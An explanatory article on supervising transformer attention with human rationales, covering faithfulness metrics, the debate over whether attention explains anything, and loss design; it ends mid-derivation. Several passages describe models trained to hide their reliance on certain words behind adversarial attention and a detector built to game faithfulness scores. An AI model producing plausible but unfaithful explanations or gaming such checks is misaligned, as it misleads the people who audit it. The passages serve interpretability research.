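# Training a language model's attention and hidden states to match evidence: methods, ablations and risks

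## What are rationales, attention and hidden states, and what makes an explanation faithful?

Language models are neural networks that process text. They are often used for classification, such as reading a film review and outputting the probability that it is positive. Ordinary training uses only texts and their correct labels, so developers learn how often the model gets the label right but very little about which words the label depended on. Some training methods therefore add a second objective that shifts the model's internal quantities towards the words that justify the answer. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the model depend more on those words or only makes it appear to.

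Take an invented review with the label "positive":

> Another Harlow film. The plot is thin, but the **acting is superb** and I **loved it**.

An annotator marked the bold words as the reason for the label. Together they form the *rationale*, the subset of the input that justifies the answer. Software usually stores it as a mask, with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for every other word. Here the mask is nine zeros followed by 1 1 1 0 0 1 1.

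A rationale stored as a mask of ones and zeros looks more exact than the judgement behind it. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) describes a widely used collection of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews, 900 of each with human rationales. The reviews average 32 sentences, of which about 8 belong to the rationale. The original annotators did not have to mark everything that supported the label, so DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with rationales, hired people to mark part of the collection exhaustively. Agreement between individual annotators and the majority was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves plenty of room for disagreement about single words. Some rationales do not come from people marking reasons. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient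 Rationales*, used film-review snippets whose rationales derive from older sentiment labels on phrases. These rationales cover 46% of the words, compared with 19% in a hate-speech dataset with human marks.

### How a transformer reads the review

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; an unusual name like "Harlow" might become two. For each token, the model keeps a *hidden state*, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token and information from its context. A stack of *layers* updates the hidden states, with each layer working on the previous layer's output. The original encoder had six layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. Each layer first uses attention to move information between positions,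 then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vectors.

Attention happens in several parallel units, the *heads*. A head computes three shorter vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of every position $j$ and turns the comparisons into shares:

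$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The share $\alpha_{ij}$ is the *attention weight* that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps them from growing so large that the softmax becomes nearly all-or-nothing, which would leave almost no gradient for training. The head outputs the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. For all positions at once, this is $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})V$.

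Suppose the review had only three tokens, "superb", "thin" and "Harlow", and their scaled scores were 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to 1, so a head can attend more to one token only by attending less to others. The original encoder had eight heads in each of its six layers, so it had 48 sets of weights for every position. Anyone training "the model's attention" therefore has to choose a layer and a head, or an average.

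Classifiers often narrow the choice by reading only one position. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an encoder that uses the words on both sides of each position in every layer. BERT puts a special token in front of the text, named CLS for "classification", that doesn't stand for any word. The hidden state of CLS in the last layer goes into a small classification head, which outputs the probabilities. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out that this one vector therefore has to carry everything the classifier needs from the whole sequence. Some useful context is lost in that vector, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). When a paper on classifiers reports attention to a word, it often means the weight that the CLS position gives to that word in the last layer.

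By the last layer, though, the hidden state at "superb" also contains information from "thin", "Harlow" and the rest of the input, so a weight of 0.67 on that position applies to a mixture of words. This is one reason researchers dispute whether attention weights explain anything.

Attention is also only one possible source of such scores. An *attribution method* is any procedure that scores how much each input token contributed to an output; another common kind uses gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in a token's vector. A *local* attribution method reads its scores from one layer. A *global* method follows information through the whole network. (Some authors use these words differently: for Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, a local explanation concerns one prediction and a global one the model's overall behaviour.)

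### Convincing explanations and true ones

Imagine that Harlow is a popular director and that nearly every review of a Harlow film in the training data is positive. The name is then a *shortcut*, meaning that it predicts the label without being a reason for it. Suppose model A learned from the sentiment words, while model B learned mostly from the name. Both give our review a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and an explanation tool highlights "superb" and "loved" for both. A reader would accept the explanation for either model, but it is wrong for model B.

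Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the distinction the field now uses between *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the sensible-looking explanation attached to it for the model's actual reasoning.

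Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness. Someone who agrees that "superb" is a good reason to call a review positive still cannot see whether the model used it, and would not need the explanation if they could. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was false. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree for a given task and model, because any explanation simplifies the model and some input will always expose a mismatch.

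In practice the two properties need separate measurements. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compare the words a model picks with the words people marked, then separately mask the model's picks to see whether its prediction changes. In one example, the sentences "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing" contradict each other. People marked "five" and "ten", while Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, picked "children" and "playing". Those words are poor reasons, but their mismatch with the human marks doesn't show whether the model relied on them.

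### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual numerical tests of faithfulness delete words and watch the probability. DeYoung and colleagues gave them their standard form. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ for the full text $x$, let $r$ be the rationale alone, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text with the rationale removed. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

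$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

If the rationale is what the model relied on, it should nearly reproduce the prediction by itself, so low sufficiency is good. Taking it away should hurt, so high comprehensiveness is good. With invented probabilities for the two models:

| | Full review | Rationale only | Rationale removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
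| Model A (sentiment words) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Model B (director's name) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The scores distinguish between the models, which the highlights could not do. Removing the marked words barely changes Model B's output, because "Harlow" is still in the text.

Either score can go below zero. If the rationale alone gave model A 0.96, because "thin" had been pulling the probability down, sufficiency would be −0.06. Kamp and colleagues show a real case in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" get a higher positive probability alone than inside their sentence. An incomplete rationale can also distort comprehensiveness. Had the annotator marked only "acting is superb", the remaining "loved it" might have kept model A's probability at 0.80, and comprehensiveness would have dropped to 0.10 with no change in the model. Low comprehensiveness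 can therefore mean that the model did not rely on the marked words or that the annotator missed other relevant words.

Attribution methods give graded scores instead of a mask, so DeYoung and colleagues delete or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. On the film reviews, a random ranking got a comprehensiveness of 0.058. Gradients got 0.142, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, got 0.187. LIME was also slightly better on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.093 against 0.112). By these measures LIME was more faithful than gradients, but gradients were more plausible because their scores agreed better with the human marks (0.385 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality).

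The scores may be unreliable because Model A was trained on whole reviews, with nothing like the fragments used to test it. Keeping only the rationale reduces our review to "acting is superb loved it", and removing it leaves "Another Harlow film. The plot is thin, but the and I."

When replacing words lowers a predicted probability, a common objection is that nobody can tell whether the cause was the missing information or the strange-looking text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs strengthening. For one fixed model, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change. But the model learned only from whole texts, so its output on fragments depends heavily on the random starting values of its weights and on design choices, which nobody expects an explanation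 to reflect. In their extreme example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Replacing any of these words with a mask token produces the same unfamiliar input, so every score is calculated by subtracting the same arbitrary number.

They then trained BERT models on batches that paired each ordinary text with a copy missing most of its tokens. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but the scores changed a lot. On yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations found by random search fell from about 56 points to 32. Much of the original score probably reflected how the ordinary models happened to react to fragments of text.

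Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, deliberately exploited the same weakness. They put a detector in front of a classifier and trained it to recognise fragments. Whole reviews go through to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations don't change. When the detector finds a review with its explanation cut out, the system outputs a probability of zero for the label. Comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based explanations and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. (Hsia and colleagues also reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better, which is easy to miss when comparing papers.) Such a system would not be built by accident, but the result shows that a high score does not require a good explanation.

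This problem has partial remedies. Hase and colleagues found that hiding words with a mask token, or through the attention mechanism, disturbed ordinary models less than replacing the words' vectors with zeros. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes "soft" versions of both scores, which leave each token in place but blank out part of its vector according to the token's importance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) goes further by requiring, as a condition of faithfulness, that the model has trained on the kind of deletion the test uses. Without such training, two models' scores may differ because the models rely on different information or because they handle text with deletions differently.

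### Adding a second loss

A *loss* is the number that training tries to make small. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label; for our review at 0.90 that is about 0.105. The methods at issue add an *auxiliary loss*:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{alignment}}$$

The alignment loss measures how far an internal quantity, such as attention weights, attribution scores or hidden states, is from a target built from the rationale. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss in the total. If the alignment loss were 0.60 and $\lambda$ were 0.5, the total for the review would be 0.405, and training could reduce it by improving the prediction, the match, or both. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. The model uses rationales only during training and afterwards takes plain text as input,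 like any other text classifier.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the loss in this form when the internal quantity is an attribution score. The attribution method has to be differentiable, so that training can follow its gradient, and has to use little enough time and memory to run throughout training. These requirements help explain why so much of the work uses attention weights or simple gradients even though more thorough attribution methods exist.

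One reason to add the second loss is that it may improve generalisation. Model B will do badly on reviews of other directors' films, where the name is missing. If the loss made it rely instead on words like "superb", which mean much the same in any review, it should be more accurate on new data. Kamp and colleagues describe a similar problem in classifiers that detect arguments in text, which tend to rely on the vocabulary of a topic instead of the structure of an argument.

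The other hope is for more trustworthy explanations, since a model that attends to the words people would mark gives its users something they can check. However, the alignment loss rewards only plausibility directly. Model B could learn to attend to "superb" and "loved" while the director's name still determined the label, a possibility Ferreira and colleagues warn about.

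## Do attention weights show what a model relies on?

Training a model's attention to match a rationale makes most sense if attention weights already track, at least roughly, what the model relies on. Three papers tested whether they do in 2019 and drew different conclusions. Most of their models used an older design than the transformer, in which a recurrent network reads the text word by word and produces one hidden state per word. An attention layer then computes a weighted average of those states for the classifier. The question is simpler for these models than for BERT because they usually have one set of attention weights per text, with no choice of head or layer.

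### The experiments of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) expected attention weights that explain a prediction to rank words much as other measures of importance do. They also expected different weights to lead to a different prediction.

For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting one word at a time. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention's correlation averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was only about 0.1 with either. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion are also imperfect measures of what a model relies on, and the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to any ranking. But the two measures agreed with each other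 better than with attention on almost every dataset, which is hard to explain by noise. The correlation with gradients on film reviews also rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately.

In the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. They either shuffled the weights or searched for ones as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. Many texts had substitutes close to that maximum. The clearest exception was the hospital records of patients with diabetes, where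 a few words probably settle the diagnosis.

The second test proves that a prediction does not require one particular set of weights, but not that the model ignored the words it attended to. If "superb" and "loved" are each enough for a positive label in our film review, moving weight from one to the other would leave the label unchanged, even though both words are good reasons for it. Jain and Wallace concede that a prediction may have several valid explanations, and that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found.

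In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) took models that sort texts into five or ten classes, set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. This removes the corresponding hidden states from the weighted average. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output about as much as removing a random one, or more. But in models that attend to whole sentences, 84–90% of the time neither removal changed the predicted class. Redundancy could explain this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

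Their next test is more informative because it allows for redundancy. They removed items from the top of a ranking downwards until the predicted class changed, so a better ranking needs fewer removals. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as ranking by attention did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. However, the test measures the importance of the hidden states that enter the attention layer. In models with mixing, each of those states already contains information from other words, so even a perfect score would not identify which input words mattered.

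### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, without using the part of the model that computes attention, so they had not produced any model that would attend in this way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, since attention offers "an explanation; not *the* explanation".

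Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training copies whose weights were equal for every word. On the hockey and baseball posts, where Jain and Wallace had found their weakest correlations, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so a dataset like that is of little use for studying learned attention. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between these runs that Jain and Wallace's substitute weights looked less remarkable.

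Then they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this model.

| F1 score | Original model, learned weights | Original model, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, weights from original | Simple model, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
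| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The learned weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, so they pick out words useful for the task. But words can be useful to a second model even if the first model didn't use them, so this is weak evidence of faithfulness.

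The adversarial weights in the last column come from the test that matters most for attention supervision. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to copy the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's:

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. TVD is the distance between their predictions, and the KL divergence measures how far apart their attention weights are. On full film reviews, one such model scored 0.906, as good as the original, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.405 between the two sets of weights. Jain and Wallace found a larger gap by working text by text, but this one comes from a working model that computes its own attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the objection holds only if an explanation must be the one faithful account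 of a prediction, rather than a plausible one. Their loss resembles an attention-supervision loss with the sign reversed, so that training pushes attention away from a target. It worked because the attention weights could vary a lot while predictions stayed accurate, and they can vary just as much under a loss that pulls attention towards a rationale.

### What the weight leaves out

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides argued mainly from experiments. The arithmetic of a transformer gives two more reasons for caution about reading attention weights as what a model relies on.

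Each attention weight multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Suppose "superb", "thin" and "Harlow" have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as before, and value vectors of length 0.2, 1.5 and 1.0. Their contributions have lengths of 0.13, 0.36 and 0.09, so "thin" contributes most. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of this product, after the head's output transformation, instead of the weight alone.

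In BERT, multiplying attention weights by vector length makes the biggest difference for tokens that carry little meaning. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage, receives very large weights (such tokens are often called attention sinks). Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between its weights and vector lengths, so the two largely cancel out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Their vector lengths still vary, typically by around a fifth of the average, so a word that receives slightly more attention than another may still have the smaller product. In a German-to-English translation model, using the product also matched source and target words more accurately, cutting the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. Length is still an incomplete measure because it doesn't capture a vector's direction or what later layers do with the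 vector.

Value vectors also explain how different weights can give the same output. If one token's value vector is the average of two others, a head can move 0.2 of its weight from that token to the other two, 0.1 each, without changing the sum. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such shifts generally exist when the number of tokens exceeds the dimension of the value vectors by more than one. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so the result covers texts of more than 65 tokens, which includes almost any full-length review. Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect and reading the rest, which they call effective attention. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reject the formal case against attention altogether. They argue that effective attention can be computed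 as a probability distribution, and that it gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for the output in tasks that depend on context.

The second reason is that the model mixes information across positions, so an upper-layer weight on "superb" is a weight on a blend of words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much the original token contributes to that blend. In BERT, its median contribution was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. At 30% of positions in the last layer, some other token contributed more than the position's own. A linear transformation could still recover the original token from 93% of the last layer's hidden states.

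Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tried to correct for mixing with attention rollout, described in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. The method treats attention weights as shares of information, allows for the part of each hidden state that a layer passes on unchanged, and multiplies the shares through the layers. If CLS gives the position of "superb" a weight of 0.67, and the state there is 30% "superb" and 50% "Harlow", then 0.20 of CLS's attention traces back through that position to "superb" and 0.34 to "Harlow".

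Rollout was tested on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The test compared the attention of the CLS position with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation for raw weights was 0.69 in the first layer, around zero in the middle layers and 0.29 in the last. Rollout raised the last layer's correlation to 0.71. But on a compact version of BERT trained for sentiment, it raised the last layer's correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13, so rollout does not help much in every model.

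Mixing information between words, which a transformer does at every layer, probably also explains much of the 2019 evidence. In both Jain and Wallace's and Serrano and Smith's experiments, attention weights were a better guide to what the model relied on when no earlier layer had mixed the words' information.

### Attention in large generative models

A generative model such as Llama produces text one token at a time and computes new attention weights over the preceding tokens at each step. The three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 has 28 layers of 24 heads, so it computes 672 sets of weights for every new token. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the explanatory value of attention as contested, and notes that most earlier tests used encoder models for classification.

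Raw attention in these models often seems implausible as an explanation. Fayyaz and colleagues compared it with human rationales, a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. On pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, the words Llama-3-8B attended to most scored an F1 of 28.7 out of 100, compared with 26.5 for random words. On a fact-checking dataset, both scored 33.9. Mistral-7B did somewhat better, scoring 36.3 on the sentence pairs and 37.2 on the fact-checking dataset.

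The most encouraging result on faithfulness comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They accept that an average over all heads is unreliable. In one of their examples, a model answers a question about the distances of a player's field goals. One head attends to the three distances in the passage, while two others attend to apparently unrelated text. So they give every head its own coefficient and score a piece of text $s$ as

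$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the generated answer. To learn the coefficients $\theta$, they remove random parts of many inputs and measure how far the probability of the model's answer changes. The finished scores matched methods that repeat such removals for every new text, at a fraction of the cost. Attention weights evidently do contain information about what influences the output. But it took deletion experiments to find out which heads to trust, and nobody could have read this off the weights themselves.

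Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, also supplement attention, multiplying a softened version of the weights by the value vectors and by gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, their method did well on a measure related to comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on the corresponding measure related to sufficiency. They also found that earlier versions of both measures can favor methods that give higher scores overall, simply because those methods keep more words in the altered text.

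*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) directly compares attention with influence in a transformer trained on number theory rather than language. It measures influence by activation patching, which replaces an internal value and records the effect on the output. The position for the prime number 31 had the largest effect but received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head examined. The position for 11, one of the two most attended, was not among the ten most influential. The attention weights were still useful for identifying prime positions as important in general. These results fit the advice in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) to use attention maps to form hypotheses and then test them by intervention.

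*Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova have suggested using other attribution methods instead of attention. That is sensible advice for explaining a finished model, but someone still training a model can also try to make its attention more faithful. Jain and Wallace themselves mentioned tying attention to human rationales as a promising direction. The results so far are mixed. Ferreira and colleagues found that supervised attention moved towards the rationales while most other attribution scores barely changed, and other researchers have trained models to hide their reliance on certain words.

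## How does a training loss make attention match a rationale?

The method is easiest to follow in a model with only one set of attention weights per text. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a recurrent network to predict the sentiment that a sentence expresses from one entity towards another. In "I respect my collaborator", the rationale is "respect", so the target is 1 for that word and 0 for the rest. If the rationale had four words, the target would be 0.25 for each of them. When a sentence expresses no sentiment between two entities, no word can justify the label, so the target is the same for every word. An auxiliary loss, the KL divergence between the target and the attention weights, pulls the weights towards the target. The paper cites earlier work that also supervised attention, using word alignments in machine translation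 (2016) and keywords in event detection (2017).

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) used the same loss in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, which studied a classifier that detects aggression in tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. They found that its predictions often depended most on words like "a" and "on". Experts then marked the smallest set of words that made them consider each tweet aggressive, and the researchers used these words as the attention targets. Only 274 of the 329 aggressive tweets had a rationale in the text, because the aggression in the others was clear only from context.

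*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to BERT with a dataset of 20,148 social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators highlighted the words that justified each hateful or offensive label. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) calls this the foundational approach for hate speech detection with human rationales, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still builds its targets the same way. Because BERT has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, researchers must choose which heads should match the highlights.

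### Choosing the position, layer and heads

Most researchers train the attention of the CLS position in the last layer, because the classifier takes its input from there. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei also tried earlier layers in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) and found that the last layer worked better.

Training the attention from CLS makes less sense if the classifier doesn't use CLS. In *Human Rationales as Attribution Priors for Explainable Stance Detection*, Jayaram and Allaway (2021) built a model that judges whether a comment is for or against a topic. Its classifier uses the average hidden state of all words except very common ones, so they trained the average attention that each token receives from all positions, across all layers and heads. For a long comment, each of these scores averages tens of thousands of weights,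 so the loss barely constrains any one head.

Even within one layer, it matters whether the averaging over heads comes before or after the loss. Suppose one head puts all its attention on "superb", another puts all of it on "loved", and the target is 0.5 for each word. The average of the two heads matches the target, so a loss on the average is zero and the heads can specialise. With a separate squared-error loss for each head, both losses are 0.5, and training will push both heads towards the same even split. Ferreira et al. average the heads first, while Mathew et al. and Stacey et al. compute a loss for each head and then average the losses.

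Stacey and colleagues dealt with the problem by supervising fewer heads. Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They supervised each of the twelve heads on its own, ranked the heads by the resulting accuracy, and compared supervising the top 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Supervising the top three worked best. Supervising all twelve also beat the unsupervised model, but by less, probably because heads have different functions and the loss pushes them all toward the same one. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy search can miss better combinations of heads.

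The number of supervised heads also affected where attention went. The share of CLS's attention on punctuation fell from 14.2% to 0.9% with all twelve heads supervised, but only to 7.7% with three. Supervising three heads in the top layer also raised the share of attention that the layer below gave to the first sentence from 31.1% to 54.8%, because gradients from the loss flow back through the whole network.

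I would not expect three to be the right number everywhere.

 

*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) normally supervised the average of all heads in the last layer. Averaging the top three instead made no significant difference.

### Turning the mask into a target

Attention weights sum to 1, but a mask of ones and zeros usually doesn't, so the mask needs converting. The two common conversions can give very different targets.

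Take a text of 100 tokens, 10 of them marked. Dividing the mask by the number of marked tokens gives each of those 10 a target of 0.1 and every other token 0, so the whole target is on the rationale. The other option is to put the mask through a softmax. A marked token then has an exponential of $e^1 = 2.718$ and an unmarked one $e^0 = 1$, so the targets are

$$\frac{2.718}{10 \times 2.718 + 90} = 0.0232 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{10 \times 2.718 + 90} = 0.0085$$

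The ten marked tokens together get only 23% of the target, and the 90 unmarked ones get 77%. If a model already gave half its attention to the rationale (0.05 per marked token), training towards this target would reduce that share.

The softmax also makes the target depend on the length of the text. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' data, full film reviews average 489 tokens, with 33 marked as rationale, while short snippets average 22 tokens, with 10 marked. With these averages, the softmax puts 16% of the target on the rationale in a full review and 69% in a snippet.

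Mathew and colleagues noticed that a softmax might barely separate marked from unmarked tokens, so they divided the mask by a temperature $\tau$ first. Lowering $\tau$ increases the separation. In the 100-token example, the rationale's share rises to 45% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 94% at $\tau = 0.2$. They chose the temperature on validation data. Readers can easily lose track of which conversion a paper used. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who use a softmax themselves, list Ferreira and colleagues as using one too, but Ferreira and colleagues describe dividing by the count.

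Annotators rarely mark exactly the same words. In HateXplain, the average overlap between two annotators' marks was 0.54, where 1 means identical marks. Mathew and colleagues average the annotators' masks before applying the softmax, so a word that two of three people marked has a value of 0.67 before the softmax. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) compares averaging with a conservative target, which includes only words that every annotator marked, and a lenient one, which includes words that any annotator marked. The conservative target gave the best explainability scores. Kamp and colleagues looked at classification instead, and mostly got better results from the lenient approach. Jayaram and Allaway give more weight to annotators who tend to agree with the others, and ignore the marks of anyone who misjudged the comment's stance.

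Targets can also come from explanations in ordinary sentences. In one of Stacey and colleagues' examples, the two sentences are "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", and an annotator explained that they contradict each other because a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Matching the explanation against the two sentences marks "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". Stacey and colleagues leave out very common words when matching, because these would match almost anywhere. They got the best results by averaging these targets with ones from highlighted words.

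Some texts have no rationale because no part of them justifies the label. Mathew and colleagues give normal posts a uniform target, as Zhong, Shao and McKeown did for sentences without a relation. This trains the model to spread its attention evenly over normal posts, which is a substantial assumption about how it should read them. Jayaram and Allaway set the loss to zero for any text without annotations.

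### Measuring the mismatch

Suppose a head gives "superb" 0.2 of its attention, "loved" 0.1, "thin" 0.3 and "Harlow" 0.4. Annotators marked "superb" and "loved", so the target is 0.5 for each of those words and 0 for the other two. In the formulas below, $a_j$ is the attention on token $j$, $t_j$ its target, $m_j$ its value in the mask, $R$ the set of marked tokens and $n$ the number of tokens.

| Loss | Formula | Value here |
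|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\sum_j (a_j - t_j)^2$ | 0.50 |
| Absolute error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \lvert a_j - t_j \rvert$ | 0.35 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_j t_j \log (t_j / a_j)$ | 1.26 |
| Binary cross-entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \left[ m_j \log a_j + (1 - m_j)\log(1 - a_j) \right]$ | 1.19 |
| Order loss | $\sum_{j \in R} \left( \min\left( \frac{a_j}{\max_{i \notin R} a_i} - 1,\ 0 \right) \right)^2$ | 0.81 |
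| Attention mass | $\sum_{j \notin R} a_j$ | 0.70 |

Some papers divide the squared error or the attention mass by $n$. Mathew and colleagues use the cross-entropy $-\sum_j t_j \log a_j$, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant and so trains the model in the same way.

Binary cross-entropy, which Kamp and colleagues use, treats each token as a separate yes/no question and compares its attention weight with the mask itself. Two marked words cannot both have an attention weight of 1, so this loss never reaches zero when more than one word is marked. It is still lowest when attention is split equally over the marked words. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) prints only the first half of the formula. For attention weights, that half has the same gradient as the KL divergence up to a scaling factor.

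As long as no marked word has more than its equal share of attention, the absolute error is the attention mass multiplied by $2/n$, which here gives $0.70 \times 2/4 = 0.35$. Under that condition, neither loss depends on how attention is divided among the marked words. This fits Joshi and colleagues' guess about why absolute error did best in their sentiment experiments. They suspect that most of the other losses are too strict about each word's exact value, while order loss is too loose.

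### What the gradient does to an unmarked word

The model computes attention weights from scores $s_j$ through a softmax, so $\log a_j = s_j - \log \sum_m e^{s_m}$. Because the targets sum to 1, substituting this into the KL divergence gives

$$\text{KL}(t \,\|\, a) = \sum_j t_j \log t_j - \sum_j t_j s_j + \log \sum_m e^{s_m}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the scores. Differentiating the other two with respect to one score leaves

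$$\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}(t \,\|\, a)}{\partial s_i} = a_i - t_i$$

which is simply attention minus target. For the four words in the example, the gradients are −0.3 for "superb", −0.4 for "loved", +0.3 for "thin" and +0.4 for "Harlow". Training moves scores against the gradient, so the two marked words gain attention and the other two lose it.

Losing attention on "Harlow" is the point of the exercise, because the director's name is a shortcut. But "thin" is real evidence about the film, and the loss treats it in exactly the same way. With a target of zero, its gradient stays positive for as long as it has any attention at all. Only the task loss can oppose this. Training settles where the two gradients cancel:

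$$a_{\text{thin}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left( -\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial s_{\text{thin}}} \right)$$

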